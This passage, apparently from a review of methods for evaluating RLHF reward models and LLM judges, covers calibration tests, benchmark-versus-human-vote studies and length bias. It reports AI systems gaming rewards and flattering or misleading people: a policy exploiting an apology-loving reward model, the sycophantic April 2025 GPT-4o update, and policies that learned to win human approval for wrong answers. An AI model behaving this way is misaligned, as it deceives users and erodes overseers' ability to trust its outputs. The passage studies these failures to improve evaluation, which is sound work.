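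As a rule of thumb, Martinon and colleagues suggest using standard intervals only when each group has at least 50 human labels, and resampling methods when it has fewer. Their test produced reliable intervals with an average of 20 labels per group, so the threshold may be higher than necessary.

Active sampling sets each item's chance of being labeled by people, giving a higher chance to items on which the judge has low confidence. It then divides each residual by the item's probability of selection, so a residual from an item with a 10% chance counts ten times, and one from an item with a 50% chance counts twice. Without these weights, the average residual would mostly reflect the low-confidence items. The method depends on the judge's confidence being low where it is likely to be wrong. If the judge makes a mistake with high confidence, people will rarely label that item, and when they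 do, the large weight changes the estimate sharply. In the same study, active sampling made 100 labels worth about 148, slightly less than grouping the conversations by application did.

Evaluators may also use earlier votes to decide what people should compare next, for example by collecting more votes on models that are nearly tied. Standard prediction-powered intervals can then be wrong, because they assume that the choice of what to label didn't depend on earlier votes. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) correct for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that evaluators would choose that pair of models at that moment. In synthetic experiments, their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. They also prove that with an imperfect judge, evaluators have to keep choosing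 some comparisons at random, because if they stopped comparing a pair of models, they would have no new human votes to correct the judge's predictions for that pair.

Ranking many models takes far more votes than comparing two. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's math leaderboard in which the data were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

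Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use the mean residual to decide when a judge's scores are safe to reuse. They fit a curve that predicts the average reference label for each judge score, using a small set of outputs that have both. In the basic version, the curve can rise or stay flat but never fall. Another version also uses response length, since LLM judges often favor long answers. They then use the curve to convert the judge's scores for other outputs into predictions on the same scale as the reference labels.

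The curve may be wrong for a new policy, even if the prompts are the same, because the new policy may write in a style that the judge overrates. Landesberg and Narayan therefore collect a small sample of reference labels for each new policy and test whether the mean residual is zero. If it is, they reuse the curve; otherwise, they fit a new one or decline to report the policy's average quality. They recommend using 50 to 200 labels per policy and repeating the test on fresh labels from each new period to detect drift.

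They tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five policies answered every prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B, which supplied the labels for the original curve
- the same model with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a policy designed to give unhelpful, confusing answers

GPT-4.1 nano scored all the answers as a cheap judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference labels.

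The raw judge scores ranked pairs of policies correctly 91% of the time, averaged over all sample sizes, and using response length raised this to 94%. It improved the confidence intervals much more. Nominal 95% intervals based on raw scores contained the true average in none of the 50 repetitions, because the raw averages were typically off by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is much more than the width of an interval based on hundreds or thousands of scores. Collecting more scores narrows the interval but doesn't correct this error.

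Treating the fitted curve as exact produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan raised this coverage to about 95% by adding the mean residual and refitting the curve on 2,000 random resamples of the data. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy. With 1,000 prompts and reference labels for 5% of them, uncertainty about the curve accounted for about 90% of the variance, so more judge scores would have reduced it very little.

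The three ordinary new policies passed the residual tests. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31, so the calibrated judge overrated its answers by 0.31 on average. Landesberg and Narayan report that this didn't change the policy's rank, but its estimated quality was far too high.

The shift of 0.31 was easy to detect. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.45, as in the earlier example, fewer than 20 labels would usually reveal it. The recommended 50 to 200 labels would reliably reveal shifts of about 0.18 to 0.09, before any correction for multiple tests. A policy that passes could still have a smaller bias, which could matter when two policies are nearly equal. In a separate test on programming tasks, where running the code showed whether an answer was correct, GPT-4o-mini showed a more realistic failure, overrating its own answers by an average of 0.065.

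The main limitation is that GPT-5 supplied the reference labels in the main experiment. The results show that a small set of labels can correct a cheap LLM judge towards a more expensive one. They don't show that either judge agrees with people, because the two models may share mistakes. Human verdicts may also vary more than GPT-5's scores, in which case the same test would need more labels. The experiment compared policies rather than time periods, so it didn't test how well the method detects gradual drift.

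A change in the mix of labels can also bias the correction. In a separate experiment on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, Landesberg and Narayan changed how often the first answer won in the labeled set, while keeping it at about 51% in the test set. When the first answer won 30% of the labeled pairs, their estimate was too low by 0.14, and when it won 70%, the estimate was too high by 0.14. The Rogan-Gladen correction had almost no bias in either case, but when the two sets matched, its typical error was more than three times that of their estimate. Drawing labels at random from current traffic avoids this mismatch.

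### Errors that cancel

A mean residual of zero shows only that a reward model's predictions are right on average. Suppose it overrates long answers by 0.2 and underrates short ones by 0.2, and half the answers are long. The mean residual is zero, so the reward model passes the test no matter how many labels people provide. Best-of-n selection would still favor long answers over better short ones. If the policy then learns to write long answers 80% of the time, the mean residual becomes −0.12, although the reward model's errors on long and short answers haven't changed.

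Errors can also be too concentrated to move the average much. In the example of 400 pairs, the reward model predicted that people would agree with it 71.8% of the time, and they agreed 68% of the time. That difference is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the residual test would not detect a problem. But the 19-point gap among the 50 most confident predictions is more than three standard errors from zero, and would be significant even after a Bonferroni correction for testing all five bins.

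Landesberg and Narayan suggest sorting the outputs into ten groups by score and checking the mean residual in each. This can reveal errors that cancel out across the full range of scores, but 300 labels leave only 30 per group, enough to reliably detect a bias of about 0.23 or more. A developer who uses best-of-n selection can instead have people label extra high-scoring outputs, then reweight them when estimating the overall average.

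Some outputs may also score higher than any in the original labeled set, especially after further training against the reward model. The fitted curve is flat beyond the highest labeled score, so it predicts the same quality for all of these outputs, whether people would like them more or less. Landesberg and Narayan treat it as a warning sign if more than 5% of a policy's scores fall outside the labeled range. The developer needs people to judge those outputs to find out how good they are.

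## What automatic metrics miss and human checks catch

Human judgments are expensive to collect, so between human checks developers track cheaper metrics. Common ones are the reward the policy earns during training, the reward model's accuracy on stored preference pairs, the score from a second reward model, and results on public benchmarks. Any of these can look good even when people would judge the policy's outputs to be no better, or worse.

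### The training reward and a second reward model

A rising training reward shows only that the optimization algorithm works, since the reward also rises when the policy exploits errors in the reward model.

Rewards are even harder to interpret if the reward model changes during training. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update part of their reward model at every training step. From a group of responses to the same prompt, they treat the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, so no person supplies a label. The updated reward model gave consistently higher rewards than a frozen one, which the team sees as a sign that the updated model's rewards are reliable. But two reward models don't share a zero point, so the updated model could simply be scoring everything higher. The team's comparison of the resulting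 policies is better evidence, although the judge was an LLM. With one training algorithm, a Llama 3 policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 34.5% with the updated reward model and 28.4% with the frozen one.

A second reward model, like the one that Bai and colleagues used only for scoring, can't reveal errors that it shares with the first. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found one reason to expect shared errors. They used reward models built on several language models to score responses to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank responses from their own underlying language model, or a closely related one, higher than other reward models did. The preference was slight, but it remained when the team separated the reward models by training data.

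If the policy and both reward models come from the same family of language models, the reward models may both overrate the policy's outputs. A second reward model from an unrelated family, trained on different comparisons, is a better check, but it may still share the biases of the people who labeled the comparisons.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

The most direct test of an automatic metric is to train policies with different reward models, ask people which policy they prefer, and check whether the metric predicted their preferences. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* with nine popular reward models that had scored well on RewardBench, a widely used public benchmark.

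They started every policy from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and had that model write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the responses. For each prompt, its top-scoring response became the preferred example, and a response from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. The team then trained one policy on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The nine policies differed only in the choice of reward model.

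Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared answers from these policies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, which the team converted into scores with a Bradley-Terry model. The last column of the table gives the result of a separate automatic test, the share of pairs in which the reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, averaged over five benchmarks.

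| Reward model used | Policy's Arena score | 95% interval | Correct answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 61% |
| None (starting model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 61% |
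| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 61% |

Four of the nine reward models produced a policy that people liked no better than the starting model. The best policy led the starting model by only 38 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy. The larger InternLM2 reward model ranked correct answers above incorrect ones slightly more often than the smaller one, but its policy scored 31 points lower.

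Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with lower Arena scores, so a developer using the benchmark to choose one would have been misled. The team had deliberately picked models that scored near the top of the benchmark, so it may still be useful for separating good reward models from terrible ones, even if it can't rank the good ones.

Frick and colleagues released their own tests as Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users on pairs of answers from 20 chat models. A reward model's accuracy on these pairs was the simplest measure and the best predictor of the trained policies' Arena scores. Its accuracy in ranking the 20 chat models by overall quality had almost no correlation with those scores. A reward model's results on its weakest types of prompt also predicted the scores better than its average results did, perhaps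 because a policy in training can exploit any weak area.

The team reports a correlation of 0.77 between its evaluations and the votes. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of that size runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many metrics and types of prompt, and the best of many results is usually partly due to chance. The stored pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, which favored a high correlation. A developer whose stored pairs come from other people, or from older models, should expect accuracy on them to predict human votes less well.

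### Benchmarks and optimized policies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) investigated why benchmarks can be poor predictors. They worked mainly on math problems and used correct answers instead of human preferences, so their results contain no human votes.

For each of 14 reward models, they ran best-of-n selection with up to 1,024 responses per problem. They fitted one curve to the reward model's scores and another to the true results as optimization increased, and calculated

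γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true curve).

A γ of zero means the two curves coincide, and a larger γ means the reward model's scores are more misleading. Reward models with a low γ generally produced better policies. But measuring γ takes more than 500,000 responses per reward model, so the team looked for a small test that would predict it.

Scores on the math section of RewardBench predicted γ poorly, explaining only 3% of its variation for one policy and 1% for another. The section pairs a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. The human solutions averaged only 219 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 407 for solutions that a language model had rewritten step by step. A reward model could therefore pick the correct solution because it was shorter or looked more human, without checking the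 math.

The predictions improved greatly when the team had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions and took the incorrect solutions from a variety of models. Scores then explained 82% and 60% of the variation. The best design explained 94% and 84%. It used three correct and three incorrect answers per problem, all from various models, and counted a success only if every correct answer outscored every incorrect one. A developer who stores human-judged pairs can apply the same lesson by using pairs whose two answers have similar length and format, so that a reward model can't rank them correctly from superficial differences alone.

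Kim and colleagues also replaced the answer key with a strong second reward model and found that the test designs ranked in a similar order, so a good second reward model can be a workable substitute, at least in math. They warn against designing a benchmark purely to predict γ, because one design that predicted γ very well explained 74% of the variation in reinforcement learning results, while another explained more than 83%. With 14 reward models, this difference could easily be due to chance.

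The problem appears in safety as well as math. Across nine reward models, scores on RM-Bench, another public benchmark, had a strong negative correlation with how well the responses chosen by best-of-16 selection handled harmful and harmless requests. This result is less certain because an LLM judged the outcomes.

RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and not previously published. In most of its sections, a reward model has to score one good response above three worse ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on it and then used each one for best-of-16 selection on seven other benchmarks. The two sets of results correlated at 0.87.

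Reinforcement learning gave very different results. The team trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 across nine benchmarks. In the table, a "matched" reward model is built on the starting policy or a close relative and trained on prompts like those used in reinforcement learning. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so their values can't be compared with each other.

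| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight matched | 55.5–68.5 | 51.2–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| One matched, weaker | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Three matched, poor | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Five mismatched | 65.8–72.6 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

Among the eight stronger matched reward models, benchmark scores varied by 13 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them varied by only 1.2. The model with the lowest benchmark score of the eight produced the best policy. A ninth, which scored 49.8 on the benchmark, produced a policy as good as the rest. The benchmark did identify the three poor reward models, including some that the team had deliberately trained on reversed labels.

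Among the five mismatched reward models, a higher RewardBench 2 score always went with better best-of-16 selection and a worse policy after reinforcement learning. The top scorer, at 72.6, improved the starting policy by only 0.4 points. A human check of best-of-n picks could therefore approve a reward model that hardly works for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model related to one's own policy, instead of downloading the reward model. Following this advice makes a second, unrelated reward model more useful as a check, because the one used for training will probably favor the policy's style.

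These policy scores come from benchmarks, not human votes, so people might still have seen differences between the policies that scored about 60. The team also reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs. That is reasonable for finding out what a reward model can achieve, but it hides any later decline, and a developer without those benchmarks wouldn't know when to stop training.

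### Why accuracy is not enough for reinforcement learning

Accuracy depends only on which of two outputs has the higher score, while reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model also has to give clearly different scores to the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. They measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance between an output's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt. If the variance is low, the scores give the algorithm little signal for making one output more likely than another, and training is slow.

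For example, suppose a policy writes three answers to a prompt equally often, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score these outputs on the same scale from 0 to 1:

| Output | True quality | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Answer A | 0.0 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Answer B | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Answer C | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 |

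The accurate reward model puts the three answers in the right order, while the other reverses B and C. But the accurate model uses nearly its whole scoring range on gibberish that the policy doesn't write. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, true quality initially rises 50 times as fast with the less accurate reward model, because its scores strongly discourage answer A.

The advantage is temporary. The less accurate reward model eventually leads the policy to answer B, with a quality of 0.8, and the accurate one would eventually lead it to answer C. But real training runs have limited budgets and may end long before that. The example also shows why the best reward model depends on the policy. The accurate reward model would give a strong signal to a weak policy that often wrote gibberish.

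Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound on training time grows by a factor of 10. They also prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that leads to arbitrarily slow improvement, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves the policy faster. This second result holds for simplified policies like the one in the example, and it shows that such reward models can exist, not that they are common. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy reward model could improve a policy more than the true reward did if the proxy induced a higher variance.

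The argument helps explain why the other studies disagree about accuracy. Frick and colleagues used each reward model only to choose a preferred and a rejected response. That choice depends only on the order of the scores, and accuracy predicted their results best. Best-of-n selection also depends only on order, and benchmark accuracy predicted it well in the study by Malik and colleagues. Benchmark accuracy failed to predict results for reinforcement learning, where the gaps between scores matter. Low variance in scores on the policy's outputs may be one reason the mismatched reward models did badly, but differences in training data and model family could also explain it.

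Reward variance is easy to measure because it needs no human labels. A developer can sample several outputs per prompt from the current policy, score them, and calculate how much the scores vary. To compare two reward models, the developer first needs to put their scores on a common scale, since doubling every score quadruples the variance. High variance doesn't show that a reward model is good, because a model that scores long answers far above short ones can also produce it.

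### Longer answers

Length can bias a reward model and also explain part of people's preference for a new policy, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries.

One common way to adjust a win rate for length is to fit a logistic model to the verdicts:

P(people prefer the new policy's answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bL))),

where L is how much longer the new answer is, b is the effect of length, and a is the preference that remains when both answers have the same length. Suppose the new policy wins 60% of comparisons, its answers are typically 100 words longer, and b is 0.3 per 100 words. A 60% win rate corresponds to a + bL = 0.41, so a is about 0.11, and the length-adjusted win rate is about 53%. Most of the apparent improvement came with the extra words.

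Adjusting win rates for answer length can also go too far. A longer answer may win because it contains a necessary explanation, which the model can't distinguish from padding. Developers should therefore report win rates with and without the adjustment and have people read some of the longer answers.

Recent training methods still produce large differences between raw and length-adjusted win rates. Huang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with several algorithms and had an LLM judge compare its answers with reference answers. With one algorithm, REINFORCE++, the average answer became 47% longer. The raw win rate rose from 15.8% to 26.4%, but the length-adjusted rate rose only from 15.5% to 21.4%, so adjusting for length removed nearly half of the gain. On another test, scored by GPT-4, the same policy's score fell slightly, from 6.4 to 6.3. These results show how much length can affect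 an LLM judge, but only a human comparison could show whether people would have liked the longer answers.

On some tasks, longer answers tend to be worse. Frick and colleagues tested a baseline rule that always prefers the longer answer. On pairs of programming answers, one correct and one incorrect, the rule chose the correct one only 31% of the time, so preferring the shorter answer would have been right more than twice as often. A reward model that strongly favours longer answers would push a policy towards wrong programs.

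They also adjusted their Arena votes for style, including length and formatting. After the adjustment, accuracy on stored human preference pairs predicted the results slightly less well, while accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones predicted them just as well as before. The stored pairs had probably been predictive partly because voters in both datasets shared preferences about style.

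### Rewarded apologies

In a case study, Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned during its training to give high scores to responses containing an apology. The policy then produced more and more apologies, the reward rose, and the training run collapsed.

They don't explain how the reward model learned to favor apologies. The training comparisons may have included many harmful requests, where people preferred a polite refusal. An apology would then predict the preferred answer in the training data, but not for ordinary questions. Accuracy would still look good on stored pairs of the same kind, because the better answer in those pairs does tend to contain an apology.

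The evidence that this was a failure appears to come from inspection by Huang and colleagues. They don't say who first noticed the apologies, and their main evaluations rely on LLM judges. But in a related analysis, they sorted responses by hand, identifying eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones for each of 100 prompts.

Someone who reads the outputs while the reward is rising can find a failure like this with very little effort, without a statistical test or a panel of labelers. If a fifth of a policy's answers contain an unnecessary apology, a person who reads 20 answers will see about four such apologies.

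Huang and colleagues compared the policy's internal activations for exploiting and normal responses. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting responses and 0.75 among the normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. This suggests that a developer could train a detector to help find more exploiting responses, although people would first have to recognize the exploit and sort some examples.

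### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure that passed automatic tests was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model also validated doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

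The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers higher, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy further. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

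Before the release, the update went through several kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations of math, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. No test used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance.
- In A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it.
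- Expert testers, who spend time talking with each new version, were less comfortable. Some said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in tone and style.

The experts did not name sycophancy as the problem, even though OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers rather than the experts' impressions.

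The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback showed that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User approval did not reveal what the experts noticed, partly because people enjoy flattery. A user who asks whether to quit a job and is told the plan is brilliant may well give a thumbs-up, and any harm from the advice would appear only later. An expert tester has no personal stake in the answer and can compare it with a written standard. The company's guidelines for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy.

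The A/B tests also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had been trained partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings, which pushed the model towards answers that earn approval, so high approval in the tests was weak evidence of quality. A check is more informative if it uses a kind of judgment that wasn't part of the reward.

Averages can also hide poor results for the people most at risk. Suppose users prefer a new version in 55% of ordinary conversations but in only 30% of conversations about a personal crisis, and one conversation in 20 is about a crisis. The new version still wins about 54% overall. In real cases of sycophancy, users in crisis may not object, so having experts review those conversations separately is safer than waiting for complaints.

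After the rollback, OpenAI committed to several changes:

- It would treat problems with behavior, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing.
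- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version and give direct feedback before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The account comes from the company itself and includes no test scores, numbers of testers or experiments that remove one change at a time. The company calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. Hindsight also makes it easier to see that the testers were right. If experts feel that something is slightly off about most new versions, that feeling alone can't justify blocking all of them, and the company doesn't report how often such warnings are wrong.

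Before release, a developer can ask testers to mark the specific answers that bothered them, which makes their impressions easier to act on. Other people could then compare those answers with the old version's without knowing which version wrote each one. A separate question, such as whether an answer agrees with the user more than the facts justify, would let judges report sycophancy even in answers they liked overall.

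### What automatic tests find better

People are poor at long or tedious checks, which a program can often do exactly. For example, tests can reveal that code fails on an unusual input, while a reader may miss the failure because the code looks clean and the explanation sounds confident.

A reward model can do well in human votes and still judge some kinds of answers poorly. People ranked the policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward third of the nine that Frick and colleagues trained. But on pairs of programming answers, the reward model scored the correct answer higher only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The results differ because most of the votes concerned other kinds of prompt, and DPO training had used mainly ordinary chat requests. A developer who chose this reward model to train a coding assistant because of the votes would probably be disappointed.

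RewardBench 2 includes precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", and uses small programs to check whether each response complies. A person could easily miss one "u" in a long answer, and reward models and LLM judges also miss such things. Among the leading models that Malik and colleagues tested in 2025, the best gave the compliant response the top score 66% of the time, and Claude Opus 4 did so 42% of the time.

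Automatic tests can also cover far more outputs. Frick and colleagues used the scoring rules of existing benchmarks to check the correctness of 81,760 responses. A person spending five minutes on each response would need about 6,800 hours. This difference matters most for rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous instruction, a human check of 300 answers has a 3% chance of including any, while an automatic search through 100,000 answers would include about ten on average.

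These tests themselves need human supervision. Malik and colleagues found automatic graders unreliable on open-ended math questions, where a correct answer may use different units or rounding, so they verified every math item by hand. For factual questions, they kept an item only if two LLMs agreed about which answer was accurate, which removed around 30% of the items. Two LLMs can agree and still be wrong, so the team also spot-checked examples.

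Developers can also test for sycophancy automatically, once someone has defined it. For example, they can ask a model the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion added, and count how often the answer changes to match the opinion. Software can repeat this on thousands of questions for every new version. This test would not detect a model that gives correct facts but praises a reckless plan, so people still have to read the conversations it doesn't cover.

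## When the human judges are wrong

A human check cannot reveal a mistake that the reward model shares with the judges. If the policy learns to exploit such a mistake, agreement can rise while the answers get worse.

For example, suppose some answers contain an invented quotation, and both the reward model and the judges always prefer those answers to honest ones. On all other pairs, the reward model and the judges agree 70% of the time, and the judges pick the better answer 80% of the time. Training makes invented quotations more common:

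| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with one invented quotation | 10% | 40% |
| Reward model agrees with judges | 73% | 82% |
| Judges pick the better answer | 72% | 48% |

A larger sample would only make the 82% estimate more precise. To find the problem, the developer needs a way to tell which answers are better without relying on the same judges' impressions.

### Judges who approved more wrong answers

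In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can have this effect on real people. They used two tasks with known answers, so they could grade the judges as well as the policy. In one, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already established the correct answers. In the other, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of about 34 tests.

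None of the rewards measured correctness directly. For the reading questions, one reward model was trained on human evaluations of arguments like the policy's, and another on Chatbot Arena preferences. The team had too little human data to train a reward model for the programs. Judges in a pilot study mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in its set.

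The judges then assessed outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version they were reading, and were paid more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, 35 people hired online had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

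| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false positive rate, in the last column, covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so its increases of 24.1 points on reading and 18.3 on programming don't come from a change in which questions the policy failed. With the task-specific reward model, the judges had an error rate above 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

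The judges worked as hard on the trained policy's output as on the original's. They used their full three minutes on both versions' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). They found the trained policy's invented evidence more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Some of its wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote. When the team used correctness itself as the reward, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards were probably responsible, not reinforcement learning in general.

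The programming reward, which was based on the two easiest tests, would have looked good in a human check. Its correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two judges. Actual correctness had a weaker correlation with the verdicts, at 0.49.

The experiment doesn't show what a longer or assisted review would have caught. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,800 words, which take about 16 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the judges' skill, and they asked only whether each output was correct. Their policies were small models with 7 billion parameters.

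### A partial replication that failed

A more serious objection concerns how the policies were trained. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task was given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The policy was given only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, which GPT-4o judged too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. When the policy couldn't find the right answer, it could raise its reward only by sounding persuasive.

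Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model but showed both models the whole passage. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They had also switched to a newer language model and prompted it to reason before answering. When they kept those changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the whole passage clearly mattered.

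The replicators also report that reward hacking was already absent in the run with cut passages, but they define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while accuracy barely changed, which wouldn't meet that definition. The replication also included no human judges and covered only one of the three settings.

Wen and colleagues responded that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper didn't mention this. The programming result has fewer problems, but the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. That result also comes from only ten judges, and the increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

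The experiment is still good evidence that people with little time approve more wrong answers when a policy has learned to sound convincing, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such policies. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and they note that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, as with the GPT-4o update.

Newer evidence is mixed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, the evaluator gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating of 5, up 48% from the baseline. On a benchmark about marketplace advice, the same training also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). By contrast, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant difference between models with and without preference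 training in how often they faked compliance with harmful requests. That comparison covered only six models, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it concerns a different kind of deception.

### Labelers who preferred copied summaries

Judges can also apply a standard that the developer didn't intend, even if nothing in the outputs is false. This happened in an early RLHF project at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. For each type of text, they used 60,000 choices in which a hired labeler picked the best of four summaries.

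In the final evaluation, labelers preferred the trained policy's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. A rule that just returned the first three sentences of the source beat the human-written summaries even more often, 97% and 89% of the time, and also won most comparisons with the trained policy.

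The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and a labeler can spot copying much faster than they can verify a paraphrase. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained by imitation. The labelers were therefore right about accuracy, but the researchers had wanted summaries that did more than copy.

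This mismatch was partly visible in the agreement rates. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. According to the main text, they agreed with the labelers 46% of the time on Reddit summaries and 38% on a separate task of continuing a story in a positive tone. The appendix instead gives those two figures for agreement between labelers, and reports 38% and 44% for agreement between a researcher and a labeler.

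If the appendix is right, labelers agreed with one another on summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers (46% compared with 38%). The margins of error are too wide to be sure of this difference, but a shared shortcut, such as checking for copying, would produce it. High agreement among labelers can therefore result from a shared bad habit.

Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to have the same labelers train and evaluate a policy. A good result would show that the policy had learned to please those labelers, but not that the labelers were judging what the researchers cared about.

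### When people want different things

Two people may also disagree without either being wrong, so a preference comparison often has no true label, as Liu and colleagues note.

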